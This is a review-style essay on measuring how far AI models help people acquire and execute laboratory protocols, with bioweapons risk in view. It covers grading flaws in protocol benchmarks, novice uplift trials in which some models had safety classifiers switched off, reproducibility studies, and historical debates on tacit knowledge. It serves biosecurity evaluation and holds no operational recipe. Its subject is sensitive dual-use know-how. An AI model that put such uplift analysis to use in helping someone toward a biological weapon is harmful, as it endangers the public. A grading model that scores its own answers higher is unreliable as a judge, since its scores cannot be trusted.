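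Measures of similarity have a different weakness, because several protocols for the same experiment may work. For example, a model might be asked how to get a plasmid into *E. coli*. One answer might copy the supplier's ten steps but give 72°C for the heat shock. The software would probably match all ten steps, but the experiment would fail. Another answer might use a brief electric pulse instead of heat, a standard alternative with suitable cells and equipment. It would share only the steps for thawing, recovery and plating, so it would score poorly even though it works.

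Comparison with a reference makes more sense when one procedure is clearly standard. *PRISM* (2026) uses it for PCR protocols, including one for a particular kit, and checks whether the model's protocol includes the right details and whether it adds wrong ones. *A Self-Evolving Agentic System for Automated Generation and Execution of Biological Protocols* (2026) argues that plausible text isn't enough, and that testers should check whether the result is an executable workflow that still serves the experiment's purpose.

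Using a model as the grader doesn't remove the problem. When O'Donoghue and colleagues asked GPT-4 to choose between a reference program and a model-written one, it preferred the reference only 56–64% of the time. They couldn't tell whether GPT-4 was a poor judge or the model-written programs were often just as good.

The choice of grader can also change the scores. When Claude Opus 5 re-marked 20 tasks in *BenchBench-Protocol* that GPT-5.6 Terra had already marked, the average score rose by 5.7 points. The 95% interval for that change, 3.8 to 7.8 points, excludes zero, although the paper says elsewhere that the two graders showed no significant difference in scoring. Opus 5 gave its own answers 10.6 more points than Terra had, the largest increase for any model.

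### Comparisons that survive

A comparison is much safer when one study changes a single thing and keeps the questions and grading the same. The ranking on *BenchBench-Protocol* meets this standard reasonably well. The two graders scored the answers differently but ranked the models in nearly the same order, with only two swaps between adjacent models lower down. Opus 5 came first under both, leading the runner-up by 7.4 points with Terra as grader and by 10.7 with Opus 5 itself as grader.

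BioPlanner's shuffling experiment is also sound, because it changed only the order of the list. It shows that the order of the parts is informative, so a tester who supplies them in sequence has done part of the task for the model. BioPlanner's experiment with extra functions suggests that selecting the right functions is a second difficulty, though the duplicate names make the size of the drop uncertain.

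In both retrieval studies, better access to source material produced protocols closer to the source. ProAgent raised step recall by 19 points and BioMARS raised rubric scores by 12 to 16. Both studies gave credit for agreement with a particular document, so some of these gains would appear even if the protocols were no better at the bench. But a protocol that keeps the source's oxygen level is more useful than one that loses it, so the protocols probably did improve, though the scores may not show by how much.

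Together, these results suggest that rebuilding a protocol takes at least three abilities that a supplied-protocol test can miss: choosing the relevant parts, putting them in order and keeping the exact details. Models have struggled with all three in at least one study. The results also suggest that a model can know a procedure partially, since GPT-4 and its successors often got most parts right and one or two wrong. Depending on the procedure, such errors may ruin an experiment or hardly matter.

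### When someone carries out the protocol

The surest way to grade a protocol is to run it in the laboratory. This removes the bias against unusual methods, because a protocol passes if it works. Few of these studies ran their protocols. The 376 protocols from BioMARS and FlashRAG were graded as text, even though BioMARS has its own laboratory, and *BenchBench-Protocol* does not measure results at the bench. *LabCompiler*, which repairs damaged protocols before turning them into workflows, leaves further validation in real laboratory experiments to future work.

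O'Donoghue and colleagues gave a GPT-4 agent a tool for searching their collection of protocols, and it wrote two new ones using functions from those it found. A scientist judged both accurate enough for a competent colleague to follow. One involved a marine alga that the laboratory didn't have, so the team carried out the other, a routine procedure for growing *E. coli* overnight and freezing it in glycerol for storage.

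The procedure worked. The thawed bacteria grew on a fresh plate, and a control plate without bacteria stayed empty. But the test was easy. The cells spent only about an hour in the freezer, so the test didn't show that they would survive long-term storage, which is the purpose of the procedure. Skilled people did the work, and the agent had relevant protocols to draw on.

One success is also weak evidence of reliability. If a protocol-writing system succeeds in all of *n* independent attempts, the lowest success rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence is 0.05^(1/n). This bound is 5% for one attempt and 74% for ten.

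SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes a laboratory check that started from a supplied protocol. A human assistant gave OpenAI's o4-mini the manufacturer's instructions for a commercial kit, the positions of the reagents and live photographs of a laboratory robot. The model wrote the robot's control program, and the assistant passed back error messages until the program ran. This shows that a model can turn a supplied protocol into physical actions with some help.

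Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible protocol for a sensitive virology procedure with AI as with the internet alone. It also reports that the institute tested this capability in a real laboratory. The comparison with the internet alone measures uplift, unlike the benchmark scores.

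However, a ratio is hard to interpret without its starting point. Increases from 2% to 10% and from 15% to 75% are both fivefold, but they would have very different consequences. Writing a feasible protocol is also different from carrying it out. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) tested both by having volunteers prepare a protocol for a harmless *E. coli* experiment, with or without a model, and then attempt it themselves.

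## Trials in which people had to find their own instructions

The largest laboratory trial of AI help for novices gave them goals but no protocols. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025. The people with models were no more likely to complete the main sequence of tasks. They did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but the improvement was much smaller than in a study where novices used similar models to answer written biology questions.

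### What participants received and what they had to find

The trial ran from June to August 2025 in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants worked alone and could attempt each task as often as they liked. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About half had backgrounds in biological subjects.

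There were five tasks:

1. Measure small volumes accurately with a pipette.
2. Grow human cells and keep them healthy through three transfers to fresh containers.
3. Assemble two plasmids from pieces of DNA.
4. Use cells to produce a harmless virus that carries the gene for a green fluorescent protein.
5. Measure the amount of a particular RNA molecule in a sample.

Tasks 2 to 4, the core sequence, model the main steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers chose harmless materials and split the process into separate exercises, so nobody carried it out from start to finish.

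The researchers gave participants a short objective for each task, but no protocols, definitions or equipment instructions. Participants also had to work out which materials to use from an inventory that included irrelevant reagents.

Participants did get some technical information. For cloning, they received the sequences of the two target plasmids and of 17 ready-made DNA fragments. For virus production, they received the plasmids but had to choose the chemical that gets them into cells. In the RNA task, they chose from three pairs of primers, the short pieces of DNA that determine which molecule the test detects. Everyone also had safety training and a four-hour course on using AI models.

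The internet group could search, watch videos and read forums, but couldn't post questions or contact anyone. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools for this group, including the AI summaries in search engines. Four of the 76 people in the group later reported using AI at least once, and leaving them out did not change the conclusions. The other 77 people could also use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The researchers chose these models partly for their scores on tests such as ProtocolQA.

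Unlike a supplied-protocol test, the trial left participants to do almost everything after the choice of goal.

### Results by task

Four people with AI models and five with only the internet completed the core sequence. The table gives the results for each task. Hong and colleagues report most of these results as differences and ratios, so the counts here are calculated from those.

| Task | Internet alone (76 people) | With models (77 people) | Ratio (95% interval) |
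|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence (tasks 2 to 4) | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| 1. Pipetting | 59 (77.6%) | 63 (81.8%) | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
| 2. Cell culture | 42 (55.3%) | 53 (68.8%) | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| 3. Cloning | 14 (18.4%) | 12 (15.6%) | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| 4. Virus production | 9 (11.8%) | 14 (18.2%) | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| 5. RNA measurement | 5 (6.6%) | 8 (10.4%) | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

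None of these differences is statistically significant. The evidence for an effect is strongest in cell culture, where the group with models also succeeded about six days earlier on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with models and 62.5% without, a difference that is significant by itself (P = 0.025). However, the researchers tested several tasks without correcting for the number of comparisons, so one result at this level is only moderate evidence.

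The researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI developers set up, provided part of the funding. It had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the study's design.

After the trial, but before they knew who was in which group, the researchers cut the success threshold for virus production to a fifth of the original amount. The original threshold was unrealistic because they had given participants only small volumes of plasmid.

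### Where participants stalled

In cell culture, the hardest part was getting started. With the internet alone, 49 people kept their cells healthy through one transfer, and 42 of them completed the task. With models, 58 people got through the first transfer and 53 finished. More people succeeded with models mostly because more of them got through the first transfer.

In the cloning task, more people with models than in the internet group produced at least one acceptable plasmid (22 compared with 18), but fewer produced the two error-free plasmids needed to complete the task (12 compared with 14). These numbers are small, but they fit what the researchers saw in the participants' conversations with the models. The models could give usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but for cloning, participants needed them to analyse DNA sequences and recommend specific fragments and reagents,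 which they often got wrong.

The requests for materials show the same problem. People with models submitted their first request for cloning materials sooner than the internet group, but were about as likely to end up requesting the correct ones. The models helped them reach a plan faster, but the plan was often wrong. At the acquisition step, choosing and assembling the right procedure was harder than finding instructions.

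Hong and colleagues also divided tasks 2 to 5 into 22 smaller steps. More people with AI access than without it reached every step except the completion of cloning. These 21 results are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones, so the results are not independent. A statistical model that allows for this estimated the probability that AI access helped people progress at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

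The group with AI models sent an average of 23 prompts a day and did fewer web searches than the internet group. Yet both groups named YouTube most often as a helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This may be because much of what they lacked was tacit knowledge, such as how to handle cells without contaminating them, which is easier to learn from a video than from text.

Scores on a nonverbal reasoning test predicted success in cell culture, although participants took the test at the end of the trial. Heavier use of the models did not predict success. Over the eight weeks, the people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that models would have helped them.

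More than half of the novices in the internet group learned to grow human cells from instructions they had found themselves, so most people evidently did not need AI to find a protocol for that technique. The researchers had assumed that 58.5% of the group would succeed at cloning, but only 18.4% did.

It is unclear how many of the failures came from poor instructions, because no group received a protocol for comparison. Time and access also held participants back. They could not attempt virus production until they had succeeded at cell culture, and the RNA task only became available in session 23.

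### What nine completions can rule out

Only nine people completed the core sequence, so the main result is weak evidence about moderate effects. The 95% interval for the ratio of success rates, with models to without, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with model access cutting the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half. If two more people with models had finished, their group would have had the higher success rate.

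The trial is more informative about large absolute gains. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% with the internet and 40.4% with models, a difference of almost 22 percentage points. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%, a difference of 15 points. The 95% interval for the actual difference runs from 9.9 points in favour of the internet group to 6.9 points in favour of the model group. Models of that generation therefore did not enable a large share of novices to complete the sequence in eight weeks.

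A much larger trial would be needed to detect a doubling from such a low starting point. With the researchers' own standards (a one-sided 5% test with a 90% chance of detecting the effect), telling 6.6% from 13.2% takes about 350 people in each group:

(1.645 + 1.282)² × (0.066 × 0.934 + 0.132 × 0.868) / 0.066² ≈ 347

To get more out of the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. It assumes that the effects on different tasks are related and that each person has a general level of skill, so a result on one task helps to estimate the others. For a new task of the same kind, the model estimates that AI access would make success about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. It gives an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. (The upper limit matches that of the main result by coincidence.)

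This estimate is the best single summary of the trial, but the researchers devised the analysis after they had seen how few people finished. It also depends on the tasks being similar enough that results on one can inform the estimates for the others. There is some reason to doubt that they are, since models helped least with cloning, the task that depended most on exact sequences. For the core sequence, the same method gives an estimate of 1.3, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35.

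Even a precise estimate would cover only part of what a real actor has to do. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to buy or set up anything, and their cloning task was simpler than most real ones. But they worked alone for at most 156 hours and could not study between sessions.

### Trials that ended with a written plan

In earlier trials, people found information and wrote a plan but did not carry it out. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes one with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half only the internet. Everyone wrote answers to five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, without being given a protocol. GPT-4 could not browse the web in this trial. The biologists who had GPT-4 used a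 special version that would answer dangerous questions.

Specialists who did not know which participants had used GPT-4 marked the answers on ten-point scales. Access to GPT-4 raised the average accuracy score by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. For completeness, which measured whether answers included the necessary details, the gains were 0.82 and 0.41. OpenAI noted that some of the gain in completeness might come from how models write, since they tend to include everything relevant while people leave out details they have found. GPT-4 did not save time, and each task took roughly 20 to 30 minutes.

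OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave at most a mild improvement and that none of the differences was statistically significant. The dispute over that conclusion concerns a footnote, in which OpenAI wrote that the difference in total accuracy would be significant if it had tested only that. The trial had five measures, five tasks and two groups of participants, which makes 50 possible comparisons. If GPT-4 had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. OpenAI therefore used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With all 50, a result would need a p-value of 0.1% or less to be significant.

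The correction is reasonable for someone searching 50 results for anything notable, but too strict for someone who only wants to know whether GPT-4 made answers more accurate overall, because combining the tasks answers that with far fewer tests. The uncorrected result would be convincing if OpenAI had chosen total accuracy as its main measure beforehand, but it doesn't say that it did. OpenAI also acknowledged that missing a real risk may be worse than a false alarm, which is an argument against a strict correction. GPT-4 probably did help the biologists slightly, although a gain of less than one point out of ten would have limited practical importance.

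From participants' search histories, OpenAI also concluded that papers with step-by-step protocols were easier to find than it had expected, even for dangerous agents. Yet very few people scored 9 or 10 for accuracy on any task except the one about choosing an idea. Participants could apparently find relevant papers more easily than they could assemble a complete procedure from them in half an hour. OpenAI reports neither a count of the protocols found nor a check of their quality, so the evidence about how easy they were to find is informal.

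Anthropic has run planning trials in which novices worked on acquiring a biological weapon, a much broader problem than finding a protocol. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, report that these trials showed notable gains with Claude 3.7 and Claude 4. They also note that earlier trials of this type were very small, with perhaps eight to ten participants, and tested one model at a time. In a ten-person trial with two equal groups, one unusually high or low score can shift a group's average by up to 20 points on a 100-point scale.

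Anthropic does not repeat such trials for every model. In its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5, it explains that it may skip them for models that don't advance the frontier, because the trials are laborious and unlikely to change its assessment. The report's biological results are under two headings, both for automated tests.

### Novices answering benchmark questions

Zhang and colleagues tested whether novices could use models to answer the kinds of questions that developers put to the models directly. They came mainly from Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, and SecureBio, which created several of the tests. Ten people from mostly non-scientific backgrounds answered short questions, alternating between the internet alone and the internet with models. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds did longer tasks under one condition or the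 other.

With models, novices' accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%, a roughly 3.5-fold increase. The study describes novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The gains varied between tests.

| Test | Internet alone | With models | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
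| Coding task with DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

The novices with models beat specialists on three of the four tests that had a specialist score. The novices had an advantage, because they had up to 90 minutes for each of these questions and the specialists had 15 to 30. The results for short questions also come from only ten people.

Models often did better alone than with a novice. On SecureBio's test of routine molecular biology, models alone scored 49.2% and novices using models scored 25.3%. Many participants checked the models' answers against other sources, and about half were unsure what to believe when models disagreed. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, which suggests that a novice's judgement could make a good answer worse on this kind of question.

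Long-Form Virology, the exception in the table, is the result most relevant to supplied protocols. In this extended design exercise, the researchers gave every participant the paper describing the central method, and access to models made no significant difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because participants had to read the supplied paper instead of searching for literature. When models did the exercise alone, they had to find the literature themselves and consistently found suitable sources.

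The earlier formula for finding and using a source shows how this could happen. Suppose people score 60% with the right document and 10% without it, and that 20% find it with the internet alone but 80% find it with a model. The average scores would be 20% and 50%, so the model would multiply performance by 2.5. If the tester gave everyone the document, both groups would score 60% and the gain would disappear.

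The evidence for this explanation is weak. Only about 15 people did the exercise, and all of them had the paper, so another feature of the task might be responsible. The researchers also accidentally left a required section out of the instructions, but this affected both groups, so it mainly complicates comparisons between the participants and the models working alone. Still, the result suggests that a trial can underestimate how much a model helps if it gives the comparison group a document that people would otherwise struggle to find.

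### Why benchmark scores and trial results disagree

The studies differ in several ways at once, as the table shows.

| | Supplied-protocol test | Zhang and colleagues | OpenAI's GPT-4 trial | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is a key document supplied? | Yes | In the virology design exercise | No | No |
| Who questions the model? | A specialist | Novices, starting from a specialist's question | Biologists and students, starting from a specialist's task | Novices, starting from a goal |
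| Is there hands-on work? | No | No | No | Yes |
| Age of the models | Varies | Early to mid-2025 | 2023 | Mid-2025 |
| Gain over the internet alone | Not measured | About 3.5 times | Less than 1 point out of 10 | About 1.4 times per task, with wide uncertainty |

The two 2026 studies used many of the same models, so the age of the models explains little of the difference between the studies. Age matters more when comparing the laboratory trial with current benchmark scores. For instance, GPT-6 Astra scores well above o3, one of the models in the trial, on the Virology Capabilities Test, but the trial gives no estimate of what novices could do with Astra.

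Differences in starting rates explain part of the gap. In cell culture, 55.3% of the internet group succeeded, so even if everyone with models had succeeded, their success rate would have been only 1.8 times as high. On written questions where novices start at 5%, a model can raise their score many times over. But cloning and virus production also had low starting rates, and neither showed a gain close to 3.5 times.

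A supplied protocol also does not explain why the laboratory gain was so small, because Hong and colleagues left participants to find everything themselves. That should have given the models more opportunity to help. The internet group may have found adequate instructions without a model, or most people who failed may have lacked something other than instructions. The cell culture results fit the first explanation fairly well. In cloning, the models' mistakes about sequences and reagents suggest a third possibility, that people needed better instructions than the models could provide.

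The hands-on work is an obvious reason for a smaller gain. A person can copy a correct answer into a form, but in the laboratory they have to carry it out, often over several days. Suppose a model raises the chance of having a good protocol from 40% to 80%, and a novice with a good protocol has a 20% chance of carrying it out correctly. The success rate would double from 8% to 16%, but this is a gain of only eight percentage points, compared with 40 for having a good protocol, and a small trial could miss it.

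How well novices can ask for help also matters. The novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues could pass a specialist's question straight to a model, but those in the laboratory had to describe a dish of dying cells themselves or photograph it. About 40% of the laboratory participants who had models never uploaded an image. But those who uploaded more images did no better at cell culture, so encouraging people to use the models more might not have helped.

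Separating these influences would take a trial with four groups, in which people work with or without a supplied protocol and with or without a model. Each participant could write a plan before starting the laboratory work. Specialists would mark the plan, and the experiment would show whether the participant could carry it out. If the model helped only the people without a protocol, it would mainly be helping them acquire one. If it helped both groups equally, it would probably be helping with troubleshooting or technique.

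## Historical and expert evidence on whether finding a protocol is the hard part

Hong and colleagues could not tell how many of their novices failed because of poor instructions and how many because they lacked skill. Historians of weapons programmes debated the same question long before language models existed, and biologists who try to repeat published experiments have also gathered evidence on it.

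### Three positions

One view is that the scientific literature is open, so finding a protocol holds almost nobody back. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, traces this view to US officials and intelligence agencies. She says in an interview (Hear This Idea, *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*) that since the 1980s they have repeated that material, technology and scientific information are all it takes to make a biological weapon. Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, calls this the standard narrative and links it to a US commission's 2008 prediction that an attack, most likely biological, would occur by 2013. Daniel Gerstein, a former under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, wrote in 2015 that the world was one "rogue microbiologist" away from a devastating attack. His example is a trained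 scientist, though, so it doesn't tell us much about novices.

People who doubt that AI adds much risk often assume that a model changes little if it repeats information that is already online. RAND (2024), a research organisation, took roughly this view after an early exercise in which researchers played attackers. It compared the models' help with what was on the internet and concluded that the models did not substantially increase the risk from attack planning. In objecting to planted errors, Ho and Berg also assume that the correct protocol is easy to get.

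A second view is that protocols are easy to find but hard to use, because most are incomplete or unclear. Ananthanarayanan and Thies (2010), in *Biocoder*, argue this about molecular biology, and Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*, found the same problem on a large scale in cancer research. Neither paper is about weapons, so applying their findings to a malicious novice requires a further inference.

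The third view is that hands-on work is the main obstacle, whatever document a person has. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley holds this view, as does Kathleen Vogel, who wrote *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?*. According to Patel's summary of a 2013 talk by Vogel, she argued that analysts concentrate on written knowledge and forget the tacit knowledge needed to use it.

The first and third views both predict that supplying a protocol helps little, the first because people would have found one anyway and the third because they would still fail at the bench. Only the second view predicts a large effect. To tell the first and third apart, we need to know whether people who already have a good text succeed at the bench.

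### Having a text and having a procedure

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers published between 2010 and 2012. The team read each paper and its supplementary files closely, but could not write a full protocol for any of the experiments without asking the original scientists for clarification. Seventeen experiments needed only a few clarifications, 77 needed some, and 99 needed moderate to extreme clarification. The published description of one experiment that needed only a few still omitted catalogue numbers for reagents and the density at which to grow the cells.

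The original scientists were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, and for 32% they gave no help or never replied. One scientist, asked for details, wrote that the laboratory had used "a standard procedure". A malicious actor would probably get less help, because they would have to explain why they wanted the information.

After this work, protocols for 87 experiments passed peer review, in which the journal always invited the original authors to take part. Laboratories started 76 of the experiments, and about a third of those (25) needed no changes to the protocol. The laboratories made all the necessary changes in 21 of the other 51. In one experiment, tumour cells that should have glowed inside mice gave no detectable light, so the laboratory selected brighter cells and ran a pilot study to work out new timings. The project completed 50 experiments in all.

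Even with complete, expert-reviewed protocols, professional laboratories had to alter most of them. In a supplied-protocol test, by contrast, the protocol is supposed to work once the reader fixes one mistake.

The result of zero out of 193, however, comes from an attempt to copy particular experiments closely enough to check their results, which is a stricter goal than getting a technique to work. Someone who wants to put a plasmid into *E. coli* can follow the supplier's sheet instead of any particular paper. A missing catalogue number prevents an exact copy, but a competent biologist can often pick a substitute. Errington and colleagues also point out that some protocols may not have worked as expected because the original finding was wrong. Their result shows that research papers make poor instructions, but not that usable instructions are rare, and for routine techniques they clearly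 aren't.

Ananthanarayanan and Thies describe a plant DNA protocol from an academic laboratory that looked complete but could mislead readers. Its sixth step was to "repeat the extraction", which could mean going back to step 3 or step 4, and the choice could change the result. In an informal poll of dozens of biologists, the common answer was step 4, but the protocol's writer meant step 3.

No quantity or temperature in that protocol is wrong, so a reader can't find the problem by looking for an odd value. The reader can't check it against the original document either, because this is the original. Someone who downloaded the file also couldn't ask the author, as people in the laboratory could. In another plant protocol, a student read "wash with chilled 70% ethanol" as an instruction to fill the tube and empty it straight away. The step means mixing the DNA pellet back into the liquid, spinning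 the tube and then draining it. The writer presumably thought this too obvious to spell out.

Some errors in a written protocol may matter less at the bench. A protocol for an undergraduate class called for a 1.5-microlitre tube instead of a 1.5-millilitre one, a thousandfold error that nobody had reported. Ananthanarayanan and Thies don't know whether it confused anyone, but a student with only one kind of tube available could easily have overlooked it.

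They also report a case in which a well-written protocol seems to have been enough. They rewrote a long plant DNA protocol as a computer program, which produced unambiguous steps in English. A second-year undergraduate who had never worked with plants used those steps as her only reference. The work took about a week and ended with the extraction of a plasmid from bacteria, and her result was as good as those of earlier interns.

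This counts against the strongest form of the third view, that no document can substitute for experience with the technique. But it is only one student, who had done similar work with bacteria and could ask a mentor how to operate the equipment and whether her results looked right. The earlier interns had also succeeded with the original, less precise text, so the case doesn't show that the clearer version made the difference. Either text may have been good enough with a mentor nearby.

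### Past weapons programmes

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) compares the American, Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes with that of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult. It describes protocols and other documents as incomplete stores of knowledge. Scientists modify common protocols and rarely record the changes, and a protocol usually reaches a new laboratory with someone who can demonstrate it. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) discuss the book's argument in detail in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*.

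The strongest evidence comes from programmes that moved. The United States and the Soviet Union both had long delays and repeated failures when they transferred work between sites or teams. Aum had similar trouble after it moved its operations for security reasons. All three presumably took their documents with them, which suggests that the documents didn't contain everything that mattered. The comparison is imperfect because a move can also change the equipment, the building and the staff.

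Expertise in civilian biology didn't carry over quickly either. In the interview, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a Soviet facility that recruited leading scientists from a nearby university. They needed about five years to learn the specialised work, even with training from experienced colleagues. American veterans told her it took them about two decades to feel they knew enough. Scientists this skilled can find and read a protocol, so most of the delay must have had another cause. But both groups had demanding military goals, and a small group with lower standards might not need as long.

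Organisation mattered as much as skill. Secret programmes divide their staff into compartments to avoid detection, which keeps the person who has solved a problem away from the person who is stuck on it. Iraq pushed out professional scientists in favour of party loyalists. In *Barriers to bioweapons*, the article that preceded the book, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) concludes that gathering the relevant information and expertise does not guarantee success.

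Vogel's evidence is less direct because she mainly studies the analysts who assessed the threat. Georgia Tech's announcement of her talk, *Kathleen M. Vogel, "Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?"*, says her case studies include Soviet weapons work, Iraq's alleged mobile laboratories and two experiments in synthetic genomics. She uses them to show how social and political factors shaped American assessments, which helps explain why analysts might overrate documents.

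Even experts can misjudge which part is hard. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley asked former weapons scientists from both superpowers whether a terrorist group could do this kind of work, and they first said it would be easy. She then asked them to go through the process stage by stage, and they changed their minds as they listed the skills each stage required. Asking about each stage naturally brings up more difficulties, so their second answer isn't necessarily right. Still, when experts quickly judge something to be easy, their opinion deserves some suspicion, and that includes the opinion that finding a protocol is easy.

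### What a few failed cases can show

The three smaller programmes in the book all fell short, but three cases are too few to show that such efforts nearly always fail. If each programme had the same independent chance of success, three failures in a row would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as 63% (1 − 0.05^(1/3)).

It is also unclear what counts as a failure. Jacques Hymans, a reviewer in the discussion that Eden and colleagues published, objects that the book never defines success. He notes that the South African programme did carry out the narrower task its government had set. A programme can also fail by military standards and still be very dangerous. Hymans adds that a 1979 leak from a Soviet facility, when the programme was still years from the weapon it wanted, might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had blown the other way.

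The choice of cases also matters. Philip Egert, another reviewer, wanted the book to cover a much cruder effort by a cult in Oregon. He also thinks its framework suits states better than terrorist groups, which weigh time and resources differently and may choose another weapon. If a group gives up because another weapon takes less time or fewer resources, its history is weak evidence of how hard the biology was.

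According to a review from the Arms Control Association, much of what we know about the American and Soviet programmes emerged after 1991, and the book relies partly on interviews with people recalling work from decades earlier.

These cases are hard to apply to the question of protocols, mainly because the smaller programmes had poor management, secrecy and the wrong staff all at once. Removing any one obstacle might have changed nothing, so their failure doesn't show which was the hardest. They also took place before search engines were in wide use, when finding a paper could mean a trip to a library, so they probably overstate how hard it is to find a document today. None of them can show whether a model could replace an experienced colleague, which is now the main point in dispute.

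### Whether tacit knowledge can be put into words

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that the third view gives a false sense of security. They think developers' safety assessments rely on tacit knowledge being a barrier without good evidence that it is. This differs markedly from RAND's report of the previous year, although the two publications have different authors and methods.

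According to the commentary *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), they begin by defining knowledge as tacit only if people can't easily put it into words, so it stops being tacit once someone has expressed it. They then break the supposed barrier down into smaller capabilities and argue that a model could give spoken or written guidance on each.

Brent and McKelvey's main human example is a Norwegian extremist with no scientific training. He taught himself difficult chemistry from online sources and completed a project with many stages alone. His notes show that, besides following instructions, he had to choose between alternatives, work around practical constraints and deal with repeated problems. They consider his chemistry more complex than the laboratory biology that worries safety researchers.

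The example shows that a determined amateur can acquire practical skill without a teacher, but it is weaker evidence about biology. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's central point is that living material is unpredictable and reacts to small differences in conditions and handling, so a biological procedure with fewer steps may still be harder to get right. Brent and McKelvey also picked a man who succeeded, while most of the cases in *Barriers to Bioweapons* are failures, so we can't tell from either selection how often people with the same motivation succeed.

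They also questioned three models from 2024 and judged the guidance accurate. This shows that the models could write good advice, but not that a novice could follow it. Hong and colleagues later gave novices better models and found at most a modest improvement in their lab work.

Much of the disagreement is about which kind of tacit knowledge matters more. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes two kinds. One could be put into words, but people usually discover it only by working side by side. The other is too complex or too unconscious to explain at all. A model trained on enough laboratory discussions might pass on the first kind. Brent and McKelvey in effect claim that this first kind is most of what matters, while the historians in effect claim that the second is.

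A story from physics, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley tells in the Hear This Idea interview, offers some evidence for both sides. During the Cold War, Soviet scientists reported measurements of sapphire quality that Western laboratories couldn't match, and some Western scientists suspected them of inventing the numbers. After the Soviet Union broke up, one of the Soviet scientists visited a British laboratory and demonstrated the method. The Soviet team hung the sapphire from a thread greased with oil from human skin, while the British used animal grease. A model could easily give that advice in a sentence. But the British team still needed about a year of practice to get the same results, and seeing the demonstration had convinced them that it was worth trying.

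Brent and McKelvey are probably right that some of what people call tacit knowledge just hasn't been written down. The sapphire case suggests that writing it down shortens the learning but doesn't eliminate it. The size of this effect must vary between techniques, and nobody has measured it across the techniques that matter for risk.

The US National Academies' view is closer to the historians'. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (National Academies, 2025) concludes that AI-enabled biological tools do not necessarily lower the barriers to physically producing what they design, and the accompanying news release, *AI Tools Can Enhance U.S. Biosecurity* (Fuller, 2025), calls production "a significant barrier". But the committee was assessing software that designs molecules and organisms, and it did not test whether a chatbot can talk someone through laboratory work. Brent and McKelvey needn't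 dispute its conclusion that much work remains between a design and a product. The committee also expects that automated laboratories may eventually lower the barrier.

Experts have still not settled the matter. Participants at a January 2026 meeting listed the role of tacit knowledge among the things that make it hard to evaluate models rigorously (Federation of American Scientists, 2026).

### Four parts of the acquisition step

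The three views are easier to reconcile if we divide the acquisition step into four parts: locating a protocol, choosing between conflicting versions, filling gaps and adapting the result. The first section's table listed adaptation as a separate stage, but the part people do on paper before they start work belongs here.

The table gives estimates of how much each part is likely to hold back three kinds of people. These are judgements based on the evidence above, because no study has measured the parts separately.

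| Part | In a heat-shock transformation | Novice | Student with some bench experience | Trained biologist new to the technique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating | Find the supplier's sheet | A little, more if the procedure is obscure | A little | Hardly at all |
| Choosing | Decide between 30 seconds and two minutes | A lot | Somewhat | A little |
| Filling gaps | Work out what "transform by the standard method" means | A lot | Somewhat | A little, more in specialised work |
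| Adapting | Notice that this strain needs only 10 seconds | A lot | A lot | Somewhat |

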